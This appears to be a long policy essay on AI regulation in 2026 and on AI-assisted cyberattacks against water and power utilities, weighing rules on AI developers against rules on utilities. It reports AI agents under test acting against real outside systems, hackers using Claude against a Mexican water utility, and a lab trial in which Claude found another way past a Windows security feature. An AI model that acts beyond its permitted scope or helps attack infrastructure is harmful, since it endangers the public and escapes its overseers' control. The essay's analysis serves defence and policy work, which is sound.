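In 2026, AI agents being tested acted against real outside systems, which led legislators in both parties to propose controls. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development or more time for safety work. Others, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the danger, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

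On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee ensure that problems are fixed. The controls are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

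Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

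The six companies gained a way to answer public fears without accepting a legal duty. They also promised independent audits, a requirement that California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. A company can abandon a voluntary audit, so the public got less than it would have from the original bill.

The accord places no burden on smaller rivals for now, because it covers only the companies that signed. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they suggest in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Outside auditors and a dedicated board committee are fixed costs, which a small company would struggle to bear. If Congress adopted the six companies' standards for every developer, with no exemption for small ones, the law would be much closer to the regulation Sacks and Ng warned about.

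OpenAI has proposed another rule that could affect competitors. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to require security measures from services that host and run models, as well as from developers of the most advanced models. Those services include the ones that offer open-weight models to customers who don't have their own computers. The rule makes sense for security because a host can watch for misuse in ways that the developer of a downloaded model can't. Whether it would shut out smaller hosts depends on the cost of complying and whether they are exempt.

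### Using the fear of falling behind

Companies can also shape policy by warning that regulation would hurt the economy or make it harder to compete with China. If a government weakens a useful rule because such a warning was exaggerated, the industry has captured policy as much as if it had exaggerated the danger of an attack.

This has happened at least as often as the kind of capture that critics attribute to Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta argued that SB 1047 would hinder innovation, and OpenAI told California's governor that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow it without improving safety. Leading the Future ran an advertisement for a Texas candidate about investing in American technology to beat China. The advertisement did not mention AI. Industry concerns also helped cut the review period in the June order by two-thirds.

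Such warnings can be both self-serving and true. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months in hacking ability, a 90-day review could use up half to three-quarters of that lead before a developer could sell its model widely. A 30-day review would use up a sixth to a quarter. The industry therefore had a fair case against 90 days, at least if the government always used the whole period. Its case against 30 days is weaker, particularly since the developer can keep improving the model during the review.

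*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering, the discipline behind safe aircraft and power stations, to support claims about their systems that nobody can verify. It warns that militaries could then accept AI that would fail long-established engineering standards for safety. On this account, talk of safety helps companies sell to governments by lowering the standards their systems must meet. That would be a form of capture, in which a company gains from a weak standard that sounds reassuring. The same could happen with the accord's promised audits if the auditors have no firm standard to apply.

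People who want to stop a law also have an advantage in Congress. Supporters of a bill generally need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, while opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. Money spent against regulation may therefore achieve more than the same amount spent promoting it.

### When "cybersecurity" replaces an argument

By October, bills in Congress differed widely on who should control the most powerful AI models. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen 2026), published in Lawfare, compares three of them. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt a model. A bill by Republican senator John Kennedy would leave that power in private hands. The FRONTIER Act, also bipartisan, would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

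Fidler and Kristoffersen welcome the attention but warn that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. The events of June illustrate the problem. A danger to water or power systems is a good reason to test how well a model can hack, but it leaves open whether the test should be secret, whether an intelligence agency should decide the result, and whether a German hospital should lose access because of it. The NSA also has its own interest, since a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to spies as well as defenders.

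Komaitis (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* that governments often exaggerated security risks to justify more control over the internet, but that AI may now pose a real threat. He thinks this threat still doesn't show that central state control is the right response, because attacks cross borders and no government can protect everyone alone.

The events of 2026 support this worry better than the worry about corporate capture. The NSA gained access to new models and the authority to classify them, and the Commerce Department showed that it could take a commercial model offline within days. No company gained comparable power over its rivals. But the two worries can combine, because a company with good connections can influence private decisions based on unpublished standards more easily than it could influence a public rule. Jassy's conversations with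 officials the day before the block show how much access a large company can have, whatever his motives were.

### What the new Congress may do

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, after a campaign in which candidates from both parties raised fears about AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the House.

The law firm WilmerHale, in its client advice *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), considers a broad federal ban on state AI laws unlikely. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate committee that leads on AI, opposes overriding the states, as do 26 attorneys general from both parties. Illinois has also copied California's law. Large developers may therefore have to follow both federal and state rules, which OpenAI, Meta and Leading the Future's donors had hoped to avoid.

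Several bills and drafts are circulating, some with bipartisan support, but members of Congress haven't agreed on which ideas to adopt. They also disagree about preemption and whether the Senate needs a new AI committee, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump has resisted anything he thinks would hold the industry back. A compromise might trade limited preemption for mandatory audits and incident reports. Large companies could accept that more easily than a ban on superintelligence, and would want to influence the details.

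WilmerHale adds that a high-profile AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation and allow more sweeping laws. That gives anyone with an AI bill ready a reason to describe the next attack on a utility as AI-enabled. Legislators should first ask whether AI's role in the attack is documented, asserted or only inferred.

### How well the record fits

Contrary to the prediction, leading companies have mostly not supported costly rules. Anthropic supported some rules and spent $40 million on electing people who favour more, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the strictest bill. OpenAI did support the RAISE Act, but after the governor had weakened it.

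The companies did make the rules less costly for themselves, mainly by keeping requirements such as compulsory audits out of the laws. They also secured lower penalties and a shorter federal review. But California's law still requires more of them than of small developers, which is the opposite of what the capture theory predicts.

So far there is no good evidence that these policies have hurt rivals or open-weight developers. This conclusion is weak because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's law hasn't taken effect yet. There would also be little record of a developer quietly deciding not to release an open-weight model.

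The best way to look for such cases would be to compare how many open-weight models companies above and below the $500 million threshold released before and after 2026, and to ask those that stopped why they did. Data on compliance costs would also help. If a company just above the threshold spent a much larger share of its revenue on complying with SB 53 than Anthropic or Google did, the law would be protecting the largest firms despite its exemption.

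California's first yearly review of which developers its law covers is due by January 2027. Since 2024, most large companies have lobbied for narrower coverage. If they instead lobby to extend the full duties to smaller companies, or to open-weight models that pose no greater risk, the accusation of regulatory capture will become much stronger.

For the federal reviews, the most useful evidence would be a public list of the models that the NSA's director has designated, with the length of each review and any conditions the government imposed. The government could publish this list without revealing its classified tests. Outsiders could then see whether models from companies that helped write the standards, including Anthropic, got through review faster than competitors' models with similar abilities.

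## Whether defences can keep up, and which rules would help

AI can help both attackers and software maintainers find flaws, and maintainers who find a flaw first can fix it. Software companies already do this on a large scale. Utilities will benefit later because they run old equipment made by other companies and can seldom shut it down for repairs.

### Finding the flaws first

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI model can find 90 of them. If the program's maker runs the model first and fixes those 90, an attacker with the same model will probably find few of the other ten, since they are the kind it misses. If the attacker goes first, they can choose from all 90. Going first can matter more than having the better model, and the maker has the chance to do so because it has the code before anyone else.

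Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders this head start by letting about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview. Within weeks, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had rated serious and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

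The security expert Bruce Schneier found the small number of patches suspicious and objected, in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic had already noted that maintainers usually get 90 days to patch a flaw and that most of that time remained. It also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Businesses that used another Anthropic tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so patching can be fast when the people who find a flaw also control the software.

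### Why utilities benefit late

A water company can rarely fix the software in its controllers itself. The manufacturer has to write an update, and the utility has to install it, often during a planned shutdown. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that known flaws can stay unpatched for years. Until a utility installs an update, its release can add to the danger, because attackers can study it to learn what it repairs. Finding flaws faster could therefore make some utilities less safe for a while.

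Many attackers don't need a software flaw. The agents in PLCBench did their damage through the controllers' normal functions, and fixing every flaw wouldn't stop an attacker from logging in with the factory password.

Small utilities are also short of staff. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a utility with 900 employees may have one IT person looking after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Most American water systems are far smaller. Palo Alto Networks found, according to Power Magazine, that the fastest AI-assisted attackers steal data within 25 minutes of getting in, while the average company takes days to notice an intruder. Learning to misuse a water plant should take longer than copying files, but the extra time helps a utility only if someone is monitoring its systems.

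### What AI has done for utilities so far

In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power and water (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Nozomi Networks, which monitors industrial systems, joined in July. Anthropic's May and June updates give no figures for flaws that utilities have fixed.

In October Anthropic began a programme specifically for infrastructure. It supplies models, engineers and threat research to 11 firms that utilities already use, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This is sensible because Rockwell could make thousands of plants more secure by improving one controller. But Anthropic acknowledged that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Sabin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that the company hasn't explained who will pay for the computing,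 and that it is unclear how the firms will test repairs without interrupting service.

The one published trial on a realistic water plant took place in summer 2025. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 imitate known attacks on a detailed simulation of a treatment plant, so that defenders could look for gaps, make a change and rerun the attack. The laboratory estimated that Claude reconstructed an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. When one of its tools failed, Claude found another way past the same Windows security feature.

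A utility could use such a system to check its defences every month, though an attacker would benefit from the same time savings. The trial measured how fast Claude could attack, and Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the plant became any harder to break into.

### Who would attack

Governments are the most skilled attackers, but they also have the most to lose. A state that poisoned another country's water could expect retaliation, perhaps military. Fear of retaliation weakens in wartime, as Iran's suspected attacks in 2026 suggest, although those attacks caused spoiled food and lost pressure, not mass deaths. States could already train specialists and rent servers, so AI mainly lets them reach more targets.

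Criminals want money, and killing people would bring a much larger police response without earning them more. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that ransomware gangs collected about $820 million worldwide in 2025, the second yearly fall in a row, and that fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid. But AI could make small utilities worth attacking. If a break-in takes $50,000 of skilled work and three victims in ten pay, the gang needs a ransom of about $167,000 to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the gang needs only about $17,000, which a small town could pay.

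Britain's government announced in December that it would ban infrastructure operators from paying ransoms. If a ban cut the share of victims who pay from 30 per cent to 3, the gang in this example would again need $167,000. Some experts at a 2025 workshop doubted that a British ban would deter many gangs, because most don't choose their victims by country. A ban would not deter a government or anyone else who wants destruction for its own sake.

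Small groups and individuals with destructive aims have mostly lacked the knowledge to attack infrastructure. Vitek Boden was an exception. In 2000 he released some 800,000 litres of sewage in the Australian district of Maroochy by sending commands to its pumping stations. He had learned about their control system while working for the contractor that installed it, and AI could give an outsider part of that knowledge.

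IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) reports its experts' view that the Monterrey case shows AI helping less-skilled attackers. That is only partly right, because the attacker was an experienced hacker, though one who apparently knew little about industrial equipment. There may be many such people, and most are probably criminals, so criminals will probably account for most of the extra attacks by 2029. AI changes the abilities of small destructive groups more than those of criminals, and these groups have the least reason to avoid killing people. But such groups are rare, and none is known to have used AI to damage a utility.

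### How long the head start lasts

Defenders have until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, some perhaps without protection against misuse. That forecast wasn't specifically about open-weight models, so Peter Haigh's December estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months in hacking ability is more useful here.

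Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw in a controller, the manufacturer takes one month to write an update, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw five months after the frontier model did. Utilities then have four months to install the update. If each utility shuts down once a year to install updates, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, only a third of utilities will install it in time. Lengthening the lag between the two models to ten months would raise that share to three-quarters. Shutting down every four months would protect all of the utilities even with a five-month lag.

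Each new frontier model gives defenders another head start of a few months, as long as they get to use it before attackers do. That helps a browser maker a great deal but does little for a plant whose controller no longer gets updates. The plant can still disconnect the controller from the internet, which protects it even from flaws that nobody has found.

### The case for rules on models

Governments can require developers to test models for hacking ability, limit who may use the most dangerous ones, watch for misuse and report incidents. The best argument for such rules is that there are few leading developers to regulate, whereas the United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems. A safeguard on one popular model also protects hospitals and banks. Such a safeguard is most likely to stop people with little skill, who depend most on the model and may not know how to get round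 a refusal.

Access limits and monitoring lose most of their effect once a comparable open-weight model exists, because a determined group can run that model privately. Testing remains more useful. If a closed model can cross a well-defended network today, utilities know roughly what anyone will be able to download a few months later. Incident reports also remain useful, since they show which weaknesses attackers are using. A law that required only access limits would therefore become outdated sooner than one that also required developers to publish what they learn.

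### The case for rules on utilities

A government can also make utilities take controllers off the internet, replace default passwords, require a second login check for remote staff, and prove that they can run the plant by hand. These measures work whether the intruder uses Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Manual operation also helps after a storm or a contractor's mistake.

The serious objection is that the duty would fall on those least able to carry it out. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote after the July attacks that "the threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal", ASIS International reported. She asked Congress for at least $3 billion over several years for state and local cybersecurity, some of it set aside for replacing old water controls and improving manual operation. If all of it went to water systems, each would get about $60,000. That could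 pay for a secure gateway and some training, but at many plants it would not cover a new control system.

Tatyana Bolton, who leads an industry coalition on operational technology security, called for a binding federal directive as well as grants. Such directives apply only to federal agencies, so Congress would have to pass a new law to impose the same duties on a town.

Rules on utilities are also not guaranteed to stop a patient state attacker. They work best against attackers who scan the internet for an easy way in, the kind behind most of the known attacks on water systems in 2026.

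### What the law requires now

American water systems have the weakest rules. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had imposed a new duty without the public rulemaking the law requires, and the associations added that state inspectors weren't trained to judge cybersecurity. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. According to Axios, legal, political and funding obstacles have repeatedly hindered efforts to impose stronger requirements. The objection about inspectors was reasonable, but there is still no general federal requirement for water systems to use basic controls such as passwords and firewalls.

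The high-voltage power grid shows that binding rules are possible. Large power stations and transmission companies have had to meet cybersecurity standards for more than 15 years, and regulators can fine those that don't. In June 2025 federal regulators approved another standard, which requires monitoring inside the most important control networks and takes effect over several years. The standards mostly leave out local distribution lines and small generators.

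CIRCIA, a 2022 law, will require American infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October, where it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) reports CISA's estimate that its 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations. But the draft covered only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, leaving out about four in five systems. Braham, where attackers stopped the treatment plant in July, has fewer than 2,000 residents.

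The European Union's NIS2 directive goes further, requiring medium and large organisations in energy, water, food and other sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Governments had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they hadn't fully done so. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). From December 2027 new products must also have secure default settings. That should help the smallest utilities most, because they won't have to correct the settings themselves, but it won't change the controllers already in their plants.

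Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill requires a first incident report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, even for some serious intrusions that haven't interrupted a service. Energy and drinking-water companies already had security duties. The bill extends these to larger IT contractors and lets regulators designate critical suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026). This is useful where many utilities depend on the same contractor.

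### Combining the two

Governments can use rules on AI models to give defenders time, and can require utilities to use that time. A government that reviews a powerful model before release could require the developer to let controller manufacturers use it first to find and fix flaws in their products. Utilities would then need money to install the resulting updates and a deadline for doing so, without which the early access might do little for them.

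OpenAI, Anthropic and others made a similar request in a joint letter in August, which urged governments to fund cyber defence and every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter also said AI developers should give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. These proposals are good, but they would also bring the companies customers and leave much of the work to others.

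Governments would learn more from incident reports if they combined those from utilities with those from AI companies, since each sees only part of an attack. Britain's bill takes a small step towards this with a clause that lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Jack Miller of the AI company HelmGuard objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had" (Miller, in *Cyber security*). The wording might also miss an attack like the one in Monterrey, where a person kept control of the model throughout.

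### Which prevents more harm per dollar

Which rules would help depends on how many utilities they cover and which victims one counts. In an example with invented numbers, cyberattacks on water systems do $500 million of harm a year, and attacks that use AI cause half of it.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Harm it could affect | Share prevented | Yearly saving | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
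| Duties on eight AI developers | $40 million | $250 million | 10% | $25 million | $0.63 |
| Basic security at all 50,000 water systems | $500 million | $500 million | 60% | $300 million | $0.60 |
| Basic security at the 5,000 most exposed systems | $50 million | $500 million | 40% | $200 million | $4.00 |

The cost of protecting water systems depends most on whether the work starts with the most exposed utilities. But a rule on AI models would also protect other sectors. If AI-assisted attacks did $5 billion of harm across the whole economy, a rule that prevented a tenth of it would save $12.50 for each dollar spent. If attackers soon switched to open-weight models and the share prevented fell to 0.5 per cent, the saving would drop to $0.63.

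Governments could measure the effect of utility rules fairly well. If there isn't enough grant money for every utility, they could choose the first recipients by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. The July attacks hit more than 30 of Minnesota's nearly 1,000 community water systems, or about 3 per cent. If basic security cut the share of utilities hit each year from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, about 800 utilities in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. Attacks come in waves, so the comparison would need more utilities than that, but regular scans for exposed controllers would show within months whether the grants had changed anything.

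There are too few leading developers to test rules on AI models by assigning them at random. The best substitute would be to track what attackers do after a company bans them. Investigators who recover an attacker's files could record whether the group gave up, opened another account or moved to an open-weight model, and how much time it lost. If most groups resumed within days, money would do more good spent on defences at the utilities.
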